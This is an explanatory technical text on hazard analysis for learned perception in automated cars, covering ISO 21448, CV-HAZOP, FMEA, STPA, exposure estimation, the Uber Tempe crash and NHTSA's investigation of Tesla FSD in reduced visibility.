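NVIDIA's design for cars brings back part of the structure that the 2017 paper recommended keeping. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026) describes a conventional driving system that runs beside the learned one. Each system proposes a path, and a separate layer evaluates both and chooses one in real time. Engineers can write requirements for that layer, such as never choosing a path that leads into a pedestrian. But applying this rule requires locating pedestrians, so the layer depends on a perception component that will sometimes be wrong.

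## Finding the hazards that perception errors cause

Engineers usually start a failure analysis by asking what happens if a part fails. With a perception component, they must also ask what happens if it works exactly as built and still gives a wrong result. A detector with sound hardware and correct code may miss a person in dark clothing at dusk and then detect the next person. ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, so a car can satisfy it and still cause accidents, as Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) point out in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*.

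### From a functional insufficiency to harm

In ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, which its committee is revising, the cause of such an accident is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance. If developers choose a detection range that is too short for the car's speed, the specification is insufficient. If a detector misses too many pedestrians, its performance is insufficient. Either shortfall can go unnoticed until a triggering condition, such as low sun or heavy rain, turns it into hazardous behaviour. For a pedestrian detector, the chain might run as follows:

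1. The detector performs badly on images with strong glare (functional insufficiency).
2. The car drives towards a low sun (triggering condition).
3. The detector misses a pedestrian in the lane (misperception).
4. The car does not brake (hazardous behaviour).
5. The car hits the pedestrian (harm).

Glare can cause a detector to miss a pedestrian. Whether that miss is dangerous depends partly on where the pedestrian is. An icy road may hardly change the camera image, but it makes late detections more dangerous. Some circumstances affect both the chance of an error and its consequences. For example, a person pushing a loaded bicycle across the lane is hard to recognise and is also an obstacle.

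How long an error lasts also matters. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next, the car can compensate by braking slightly harder, but not after a long run of misses. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore works with patterns of misperceptions instead of single errors.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes the hazard analysis in ISO 21448 as an addition to the one in ISO 26262. The ISO 21448 analysis also covers foreseeable misuse and confusing controls or displays. Analysts still use severity and controllability classes, but they do not assign an ASIL. Instead, developers set criteria for acceptable risk and must look for the causes of any hazardous behaviour that could injure someone and that people cannot always control.

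Keeping the two analyses apart can leave gaps. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that developers have traditionally excluded components rated QM, the level below ASIL A, from rigorous safety evaluation. If these components use AI, they can still contribute to SOTIF hazards.

The standard divides the scenarios a car may meet into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number as follows:

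| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the component, adding a safeguard or restricting where the car may drive. They have to find unknown hazardous scenarios before they can deal with them, so much of the work in SOTIF is searching for these scenarios.

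### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

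The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
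| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system's prediction of an object's path depended on how it classified the object. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It treated an object classified as "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Earlier positions normally helped refine the prediction, but the system discarded them every time the classification changed. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

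Uber had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. The system could use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross there, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

By a rough calculation, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have given the car enough time to stop. At that moment, the system was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its deceleration by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 20 m/s (45 mph), braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car would have travelled about 26 metres, and it would have needed another 16 metres to stop. At its original speed, the car covered those 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin at least that long before impact.

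When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, as designed. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had reduced the risk of ghost braking by accepting more missed braking, and it relied on the operator to compensate, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

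The woman's crossing was foreseeable. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing between junctions, and their training covered such encounters. The NTSB concluded that developers should anticipate this risk when they test in cities. In SOTIF terms, pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk belonged in area 2. The system's practice of deleting an object's history may have belonged in area 3, because it becomes dangerous only when the object's class keeps changing.

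After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. It then replayed the sensor data with a version from September 2018. Uber told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

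### Guide words and the vision process

Analysts can search for such weaknesses with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. They divide a plant into parts, list each part's parameters and combine every parameter with a set of guide words. For example, when they combine "no" with "flow", they ask what could stop the flow in a pipe and what would happen next.

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the method to computer vision. They preferred it to other safety analyses because it works when analysts know little about a system in advance. They started with a general model of how information travels from a scene to an algorithm. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets one or more objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for the algorithm. They divided this process into seven locations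 with 52 parameters. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

The team then considered 17 guide words for each parameter, which makes 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. They found several problems for some combinations and ended with 947 entries. At least three people covered each location, and the group compared their findings. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts spent a year on the work. For example, applying "more" to the intensity of a light source gives overexposed objects. Applying "where else" to the camera's aperture gives reflections inside the lens, which an algorithm may mistake for an object.

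Zendel and colleagues call these entries hazards, but they use the word for anything that causes a loss of information. Most of the entries would count as possible triggering conditions under ISO 21448. The list covers nothing beyond the algorithm, so it does not show what a vehicle would do with the faulty result or whether anybody would be hurt.

They tested the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points in two camera images. Experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and looked for them in three public collections of test images. KITTI, a set of road scenes, contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter of them. They then ran six stereo algorithms. Error rates in the areas that the experts had marked as problematic were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for the whole images. Randomly placed areas of the same size had roughly the same error rates as the whole images,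 so the size of the marked areas did not explain the difference.

The results for KITTI were less reliable than the others because reflections and very dark materials also disturbed the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances. The reference data were therefore often missing where the algorithms had most trouble. A later study, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), used nine algorithms and five collections and again found that images with listed problems tended to be difficult. Both experiments support the list as a guide to choosing test images, but neither tested learned pedestrian detectors.

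Analysts can also apply guide words to what a detector reports. The following table does this for a pedestrian detector in a camera-only emergency-braking system:

| Guide word | Wrong output | Possible triggering condition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No box around a pedestrian | Dark clothing against a hedge at dusk | No braking |
| As well as | A box where nobody is standing | Life-size figure on a poster | Ghost braking |
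| More | Two boxes around one pedestrian | Large rucksack | Usually none |
| Part of | A box around the upper body only | Parked car hides the legs | Distance too large, late braking |
| Other than | Pedestrian reported as a cyclist | Person pushing a bicycle | Wrong predicted path, late or no braking |
| Where else | A box beside the true position | Reflection in a wet road | Braking at the wrong time |
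| Late | First box appears at close range | Glare that ends under a bridge | Hard braking, possibly a collision |
| Temporal aperiodic (irregular in time) | Box repeatedly appears and disappears | Person walks behind a row of trees | Tracking restarts, late braking |

People who know about cameras and neural networks can fill in the third column, but the last column requires knowledge of the rest of the car, so a perception supplier cannot complete the table without the carmaker. If the braking software keeps a pedestrian's position in memory for half a second, for example, a flickering box may do no harm. *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, a thesis on automated driving, likewise argues that nobody can tell whether a perception error is hazardous without considering both the later processing and the driving situation.

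### Failure modes of a classifier

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list failures and their effects, rank the failures by probability and severity, and act on the worst, as *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) explains. For a camera, the list might include a dirty lens or a broken heater. A perception algorithm needs different entries. Hoss and colleagues distinguish errors about an object's existence, its state (such as its speed), and its class.

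Salay, Angus and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*, adapted the method to classification errors. Their version, classification failure mode and effects analysis (CFMEA), traces the effects of misclassification from perception into the control of the car. It considers both uncertain classifications and deliberate attacks on the classifier. They demonstrated it on a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Developers can use the analysis to assess which misclassifications carry the most risk and decide where the network most needs improvement.

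The Tempe system had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and other. It could give an object of any class three wrong labels, so an analyst would have to examine 12 confusions. Mistaking a car for a bicycle in the same lane might change little. If the system labeled a pedestrian "other", however, it would predict that she would stay still, and if it labeled her a bicycle, it would predict that she would follow the lane. An analyst who compared these predictions with a person walking across the road would have found both problems.

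The same list could easily omit the deletion of her earlier positions when her assigned class changed. To find it, the analysts would have to examine changes of class as well as wrong classes. They would then have to analyze sequences of outputs, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length.

Analysts can also use FMEA to examine how a team develops a model. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies the version of FMEA for manufacturing processes to an eleven-step machine-learning pipeline, which starts with writing data requests and collecting the data. If a request leaves out people pushing bicycles, for example, the analyst can trace the omission through collection and training to a possible misclassification on the road. This helps find causes that examining the finished network's parameters would not reveal, but it does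 not replace an analysis of how the car reacts to the error.

### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the accidents to prevent and works towards their causes. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to avoid. They draw a diagram of everything that exercises control, including people, with the commands each sends and the feedback each receives. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally what could lead to it. A braking command can be unsafe in four ways:

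- The controller does not brake although a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- The controller brakes although the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind.
- The controller brakes too late.
- The controller releases the brakes too soon.

In this diagram, a perception component provides the feedback that the controller uses to maintain an internal model of the road. Wrong feedback makes that model wrong. If the model places a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the lane, the controller can follow its rules and still issue an unsafe command. STPA can therefore explain accidents in which no part is broken, which makes it suitable for learned perception.

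For the Tempe car, an analyst would ask what could make the controller brake too late for a person in its path. Possible answers include a wrong classification, the loss of earlier positions and the one-second delay. Because the diagram includes the operator, the analyst would also have to ask what happens if she is not watching. The diagram would also include Volvo's emergency-braking system, which Uber's design switched off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

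STPA can reveal dangerous combinations that an analysis of one component would miss. But its results depend on the diagram, so an analyst who leaves out the step that deletes an object's history will not find the problem there. STPA also does not examine the camera and detector in detail. It can establish that "pedestrian reported too late" is dangerous, but not that low sun or a bicycle causes this error. Applying guide words to the vision process helps to find such causes. Neither method provides a probability, so engineers must estimate separately how often the triggering conditions occur.

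### Can a weakness of neural networks have an ASIL?

These methods look for particular errors and their effects. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start instead from five general weaknesses of neural networks. They consider a camera-based perception system in a car that drives itself at least part of the time. They rate each weakness with the HARA from ISO 26262 and with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), its counterpart in the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. TARA rates an attack's impact and feasibility.

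| Weakness | Hazard in the HARA | Risk in the TARA |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Missed objects in unfamiliar conditions | High |
| Poor efficiency | Perception too slow for timely braking or steering | Medium or low |
| Poor explainability | Failure modes remain hidden during operation | Medium |
| Poor plausibility | Impossible outputs, such as false obstacles, trigger wrong manoeuvres | Medium |
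| Poor robustness | Manipulated inputs cause misclassification | High |

Combining the two analyses covers attacks that a safety team would leave out if it considered only accidental conditions. A sticker that makes a network interpret a vehicle as empty road causes a missed detection, just as glare can, but nobody can estimate an attacker's behaviour from weather statistics. Pavlitska and colleagues also consider a second route, in which an attacker adds manipulated images to the training data, and rate it as highly feasible.

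The ASILs are harder to justify. An ASIL applies to a hazardous event, such as a failure to brake for a pedestrian on an unlit road. Poor generalisation is a functional insufficiency that can cause many such events, and poor robustness or slow processing can cause the same failure to brake. Developers who rate these weaknesses separately may therefore rate one event several times, with different results.

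Poor explainability fits the scheme least. A network that nobody can interpret is just as opaque when its output is correct, so an analyst cannot pick out a particular situation and estimate its exposure. Opacity also has no severity until the network makes some other error. Pavlitska and colleagues write that poor explainability is "not directly hazardous", yet they include it among the hazards and give it the worst controllability class because the driver would be unaware of the malfunction. That reason refers to an unspecified malfunction, which should receive the ASIL instead. Explainability still matters for the safety case, because opacity makes verification harder.

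The controllability ratings are also inconsistent because they assume different vehicles. For false obstacles, Pavlitska and colleagues choose C2 because the driver may be able to regain control. For manipulated inputs, they choose C3 because a car at level 4 of driving automation or above cannot fall back on a driver. In a level 4 car, that argument for C3 applies to every row. A level 3 car does have a driver, but that person may be doing something else until the car requests a takeover, and the car may not request one if it has misperceived the road.

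A C2 rating for false obstacles is also doubtful when the driver is attentive, since Borg and colleagues rated ghost braking C3. Controllability still applies to a driverless car, because a following driver may brake in time.

The Tempe crash shows how unreliable it can be to assume that someone is watching. The operator's only task was to supervise the system and the road, but she spent 34 percent of her time in the moving car looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. An analyst could have defended a favourable controllability rating by pointing to what an alert person can do, but the actual risk depended on how alert the operator would be after many uneventful trips.

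Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own judgement to assign the ratings, without accident data or a wider panel of experts. Their study is useful as a list of weaknesses to investigate. To obtain ASILs that engineers could use, they would need to turn each weakness into specific wrong outputs, combine these with driving situations and state who is expected to react.

### How complete the search can be

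No method can show that analysts have found every triggering condition. Zendel and colleagues calculate that there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of only 640 by 480 pixels. Guide words make the search manageable by grouping images under phrases such as "too much light", but a group may contain both images that a detector handles well and images on which it fails.

The length of a list is not evidence that it is complete. Zendel and colleagues did not consider their 947 entries final and planned to add more with experience. By 2018, the list had about 1,500 entries, according to Murschitz's *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*. Two teams can check for gaps by working independently and comparing their lists. A small overlap would suggest that many conditions are still missing, but a large overlap would be weaker evidence of completeness, because engineers with similar training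 tend to overlook the same things.

Guide words describe conditions that people can recognise, such as fog, glare and hidden legs. A neural network may instead react to a faint pattern that people do not notice or have no word for. The adversarial inputs in the study by Pavlitska and colleagues exploit this sensitivity. Adding more experts would not remove this difficulty, because they could list "unusual texture" without knowing which textures cause a detector to fail.

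ISO 21448 therefore combines analysis with testing to find unknown scenarios, and it requires developers to continue the search once the car is on the road. Driving experience helps only if someone examines it for near misses. After 50,000 trips along the Tempe route, Uber's cars had encountered pedestrians crossing between junctions, but their software still had no provision for them.

Analysts are more likely to cover all the effects of perception errors than all their triggers. Countless conditions can make a detector fail, but its wrong outputs fall into a few groups: missing objects, invented objects, wrong positions or speeds, wrong classes and wrong timing. Developers can examine how the car reacts to each, alone and in sequence, without knowing every cause. For example, keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changes helps whether the change comes from a bicycle, poor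 light or something nobody has thought of.

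## Estimating exposure to dangerous situations and difficult conditions

A list of triggering conditions does not show how much risk each one adds. Engineers also need to know how often the car meets these conditions, and how often a failure there could hurt someone. ISO 26262 uses "exposure" only for how often the car is in a situation where a malfunction would be dangerous. For a perception component, the word can mean any of three quantities:

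| Quantity | Invented example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| How often the car is in a situation where an error would be dangerous | Someone crosses in front of the car once every 10 hours of driving |
| How often a triggering condition holds in that situation | The sun is low and directly ahead in 5 percent of these crossings |
| The operational profile, the distribution of all inputs that the component receives | The sun is low and directly ahead in 2 percent of all images |

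In this example, someone crosses in front of the car in low sun once every 200 hours. An engineer who used the 2 percent from the images would underestimate this as once every 500 hours, because many people walk home when the sun is setting. Averages over images can also mislead because a car that waits at a crossing for a minute and takes ten images a second collects 600 images of pedestrians when failing to detect a pedestrian would harm nobody.

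*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety analysis for BMW's first level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. When rating a hazard, the team describes the situation only by features that affect the consequences of the car's behaviour. They leave out features that could cause the behaviour, such as rain, which can make the car brake too late. This greatly reduces the number of situations to analyse.

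It also avoids setting the ASIL too low. "A pedestrian crosses at night in the rain" is rarer than "a pedestrian crosses", so it could get a lower exposure class and therefore a lower ASIL, even though the detector is more likely to fail in those conditions. ISO 26262 warns against lowering an ASIL by dividing situations too finely.

Developers still have to consider the rain later. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) does this by combining the operational design domain with possible triggering conditions to obtain test scenarios.

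### Counting events or measuring time

ISO 26262 allows analysts to rate exposure by frequency or by duration. Frequency suits brief events that require a reaction, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Duration suits lasting situations in which the system could cause harm at any moment, such as driving with another vehicle close behind, when ghost braking is dangerous.

Werling and colleagues use a different formula for each:

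rate of dangerous failures = (situations per hour) × (probability of failure in each situation)

rate of dangerous failures = (share of time in the situation) × (failures per hour in it)

If a pedestrian steps out once every 10 hours and the system fails to brake for one in 1,000 pedestrians, there is one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. If the system also brakes for nothing once every 2,000 hours, and another vehicle is close behind 20 percent of the time, unnecessary braking also causes one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. To obtain an injury rate, Werling and colleagues multiply each rate by the chance of a collision and the chance that a collision injures someone.

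Choosing the wrong scale can change the required level considerably. Suppose another car cuts in closely once during a typical half-hour drive, and the manoeuvre lasts two seconds. It takes up about 0.1 percent of driving time, and anything below 1 percent is E2 at most on the duration scale. A situation that occurs on almost every drive is E4 on the frequency scale. With severity S3 and controllability C3, the duration scale gives ASIL B and the frequency scale gives ASIL D.

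### Why rare conditions produce more errors

A HARA lowers the ASIL for rarer situations because they contribute less risk. This works if the chance of failure does not depend on the situation, as with a chip that wears out at the same rate whether or not the pedestrian ahead is wearing a dark coat.

A learned detector may well fail more often when a person wears an unusual coat, because conditions that are rare on the road are usually rare in its training data too. Some rare conditions, such as fog and darkness, are also difficult in themselves because they remove information from the image that more training examples cannot fully replace.

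Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent in night rain. For simplicity, the car drives only in these two conditions and meets pedestrians equally often in both. These numbers are invented. If night rain makes up 2 percent of driving, the overall miss rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%.

If night rain makes up 20 percent, it is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%.

| Share of driving in night rain | Overall miss rate | Share of all misses that occur in night rain |
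|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.18% | 17% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 71% |

An analyst who considered only exposure would expect 2 percent of the misses in the first row to occur in night rain, but the actual share is 17 percent. If a condition is ten times rarer than another and the detector fails at ten times the rate in it, both conditions produce the same number of misses. Lowering the ASIL for the rarer condition would then be unjustified.

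A low overall miss rate is also compatible with complete failure in one condition. If fog makes up 0.1 percent of driving and the detector misses every pedestrian in fog, the average rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes giving each difficult condition its own limit. If wᵢ is the share of operation in condition i and pᵢ is the probability of failure in that condition, then

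w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the limit for the whole system. This makes developers examine each condition separately, but it does not by itself protect people in the rarest ones. A very small wᵢ allows a very large pᵢ, so regulators would also need a maximum failure probability that applies in every condition.

Developers can weaken the link between rarity and error by collecting or simulating more images of night rain, but they then have to track how common night rain is on the road. If half the images in a test set show night rain, the detector above misses 5.5 percent of pedestrians, far more than in either row of the table. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) therefore recommends planning for scenario statistics while collecting scenarios. Recordings that engineers chose because they looked interesting do not show how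 often such scenes occur.

### Exposure that depends on other things

Rain can make a pedestrian harder to detect and also make the road slippery. Multiplying average values then gives the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it rains during 10 percent of driving:

| | Pedestrians missed | Misses that lead to a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1% | 20% |
| Rain | 10% | 60% |

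On average, the detector misses 1.9 percent of pedestrians, and a miss leads to a collision 24 percent of the time. Multiplying these averages gives a collision in 0.46 percent of encounters, but the correct figure is 0.78 percent, found by calculating dry and rainy driving separately and adding the results. Werling and colleagues recommend either dividing such a scenario into smaller ones or using cautious estimates. Dividing it is safe at this stage because each smaller scenario keeps its own failure probability, which a HARA does not record.

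A car's behaviour also affects its exposure. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) considers a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². In a conventional car, analysts can estimate from statistics how often drivers need to brake harder than this. But an automated car chooses its own speed and distance. If its developers instruct it to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will keep larger margins and rarely need 4 m/s².

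Warg and colleagues warn that this can lead to circular reasoning. An analyst might assume that emergencies are rare because the car drives cautiously, and then accept a weaker detector because emergencies are rare. But the car can slow down for a pedestrian near the kerb only if it has detected her. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also notes that exposure to a class of scenarios always depends on the driving system.

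Exposure also varies with place and season. Warg and colleagues give the examples of snow and of pedestrians running across the street. If a company moves the detector from a city with 2 percent night rain to one with 20 percent, its miss rate rises from 1.18 to 2.8 percent with the same software. Similarly, the risk in November may be well above the yearly average.

Even in one city, an estimate can become outdated after release. Residents may start riding a new kind of electric scooter, the road authority may change its lane markings, and camera lenses get scratched. Werling and colleagues include monitoring during operation to find differences between the real environment and their model of it. If necessary, the company can temporarily deactivate the system on particular stretches of road.

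### Where the estimates come from

The German car industry's catalogue of exposure classes is a quick way to rate common situations, but a detector's developers also need to know how often difficult conditions occur. Weather records give the hours of rain or fog at a weather station but not the number of people driving at the time, and heavy snow may keep many drivers at home. Crash typologies, which group accidents by what the vehicles were doing beforehand, help identify dangerous situations. They cannot be used to tell how often a situation occurs, because they leave out the times drivers got through it safely.

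Naturalistic driving data, recorded during ordinary driving, include these uneventful cases. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) used such data to model how often a car has to brake for a hazard. Their recordings came from human drivers on multi-lane roads with complex junctions, at speeds up to 80 km/h. They classified each moment by whether the car was in a junction, going faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and slowing by at least 2 m/s². This gave eight states with 56 possible changes between them.

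Between junctions, the recordings contained 2,870 changes from fast driving to fast braking. The estimated rate of 171 per hour corresponds to about 21 seconds of driving, on average, before the braking began. The estimate for the same change inside a junction relied on only two observations. A count of two is statistically compatible with a true average from about 0.2 to 7, so even a good data set provides little information about a rare event.

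Popov and colleagues assume that a hazard occurs regardless of whether the car detects it. This is reasonable when a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. But how often a driver has to brake also depends on following distance, and the data contain the distances that human drivers chose. An automated car that follows more closely would need to brake more often.

Fleet logs, the data that customers' cars send to the manufacturer, can cover far more driving. Werling and colleagues suggest using them to estimate how often a scenario occurs, provided that engineers define it precisely. To count "a slower car cuts in", for example, engineers have to state how much slower and how close. However, Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter about Tesla's crash data that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the manufacturer may receive nothing from some of the worst accidents.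 A log of detected pedestrians also leaves out anyone the detector missed. To find them, engineers need another sensor or people to check the recordings.

### A risk norm instead of a list of situations

Warg and colleagues consider the HARA in ISO 26262 unsuitable for automated driving because exposure depends so much on the car's decisions and surroundings. They add that the number of possible situations is practically infinite unless the operational design domain is very limited, so nobody can show that a list of them is complete. A fixed loss of performance, such as weaker brakes, is also not necessarily a hazard if the car accounts for it when driving.

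Their alternative is a quantitative risk norm, which limits how often each kind of harm may occur. Developers first define consequence classes, such as severe injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each. They then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, such as collisions with a pedestrian below 10 km/h and at higher speeds. Each type contributes to one or more consequence classes. For every consequence class j, the contributions of all n incident types must satisfy

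fⱼ,₁ + fⱼ,₂ + … + fⱼ,ₙ < Fⱼ,

where fⱼ,ₖ is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and Fⱼ is the limit for that consequence. The maximum frequency of each incident type becomes a safety goal. The following example uses invented frequencies per billion hours and assumes that 2 percent of the slower collisions cause severe injuries, while 30 percent of the faster ones cause severe injuries and 5 percent cause deaths:

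| Incident type | Allowed frequency | Severe injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian below 10 km/h | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Collision with a pedestrian at 10 km/h or more | 16 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Limit | | 10 | 1 |

The rest of each limit is available for other incidents, such as collisions between vehicles. Warg and colleagues also propose classes for harmless but undesirable events, such as forcing another driver to brake hard.

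A developer can show that this list of incident types is complete, because every collision with a pedestrian happens either below 10 km/h or at 10 km/h or more. But the list does not identify what causes the collisions, and Warg and colleagues accept that engineers still have to analyse scenarios and failures when they design the system to meet the goals.

A risk norm removes the list of situations from the safety goals, but developers still have to estimate exposure to derive requirements from those goals. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) calculates the highest acceptable probability of hitting a pedestrian in an encounter by dividing the average time between encounters by the required average time between accidents. For example, if the norm allows one accident of a certain severity every 10⁸ hours, and the car encounters a pedestrian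 every 10 hours in town and every 10,000 hours on a motorway, the limits are 10⁻⁷ per encounter in town and 10⁻⁴ on the motorway. The car can therefore be a thousand times more likely to hit a pedestrian in a motorway encounter and still meet the norm, although motorways are also where training images of pedestrians are hardest to obtain.

The result also depends on whose driving the norm applies to. If it applies to a fleet's average, a few people who often drive in bad conditions may face a much higher risk than everyone else. Warg and colleagues require the safety case to hold throughout the operational design domain, regardless of where, when and how people use the car. Taken literally, this means the car must meet the norm even for someone who drives only in night rain. That would protect such drivers and the people around them, but the detector would have to meet the limit with its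 10 percent miss rate instead of its 1.18 percent average.

Warg and colleagues also leave open how safe is safe enough, so their method arguably lacks its most important number. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 has the same gap, because it does not state which level of risk its ASILs are meant to achieve. With a risk norm, someone at least has to choose a figure that others can examine.

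*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses the norm while the car is driving to adapt the limits on its planned path to the current situation. In the paper's simulation, a pedestrian crossed unexpectedly while another vehicle followed the car, so braking too little and braking too hard were both dangerous. Considering several levels of injury made the simulated driving safer. On a real road, this approach can account for poor visibility only if the car detects it.

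### The US investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

Four reported crashes in reduced visibility prompted NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was poor.

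NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), on 18 March 2026, with nine crashes identified, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

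NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on the same day, extended it from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents for review. The upgrade could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common". A developer would therefore struggle to justify weak requirements by arguing that such conditions are rare. They may still be scarce in the training data. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility. It also asked how far away FSD can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The answers could show whether the system does worse in conditions with fewer examples.

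Nobody can calculate a crash rate for these conditions from the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so the number of crashes is uncertain. The distance driven in poor visibility is also missing. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. If FSD covered a billion miles, ten million of them in strong glare, dividing the glare crashes by the total mileage would understate the crash rate in glare by a factor of 100.

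The driver is supposed to compensate for the system's errors, but glare and fog affect people's eyes as well as cameras. An analyst who rates controllability from reactions in clear weather would therefore underestimate the risk. According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may also have been unaware that FSD's vision was degraded or that they had to intervene. In its letter, NHTSA notes that Tesla changed the warning for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its sound, and asks why.

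NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of the 24 answers, including the details of individual crashes and the changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

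## Deriving an error limit for a car's object detector

Borg and colleagues borrowed SMIRK's limit of 7 percent missed pedestrians from another detector, so the figure does not show how many collisions it would allow. *The missing link* (Salay and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to calculate this, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which connects a whole car's crash rate to the error rates that engineers measure when they test a detector.

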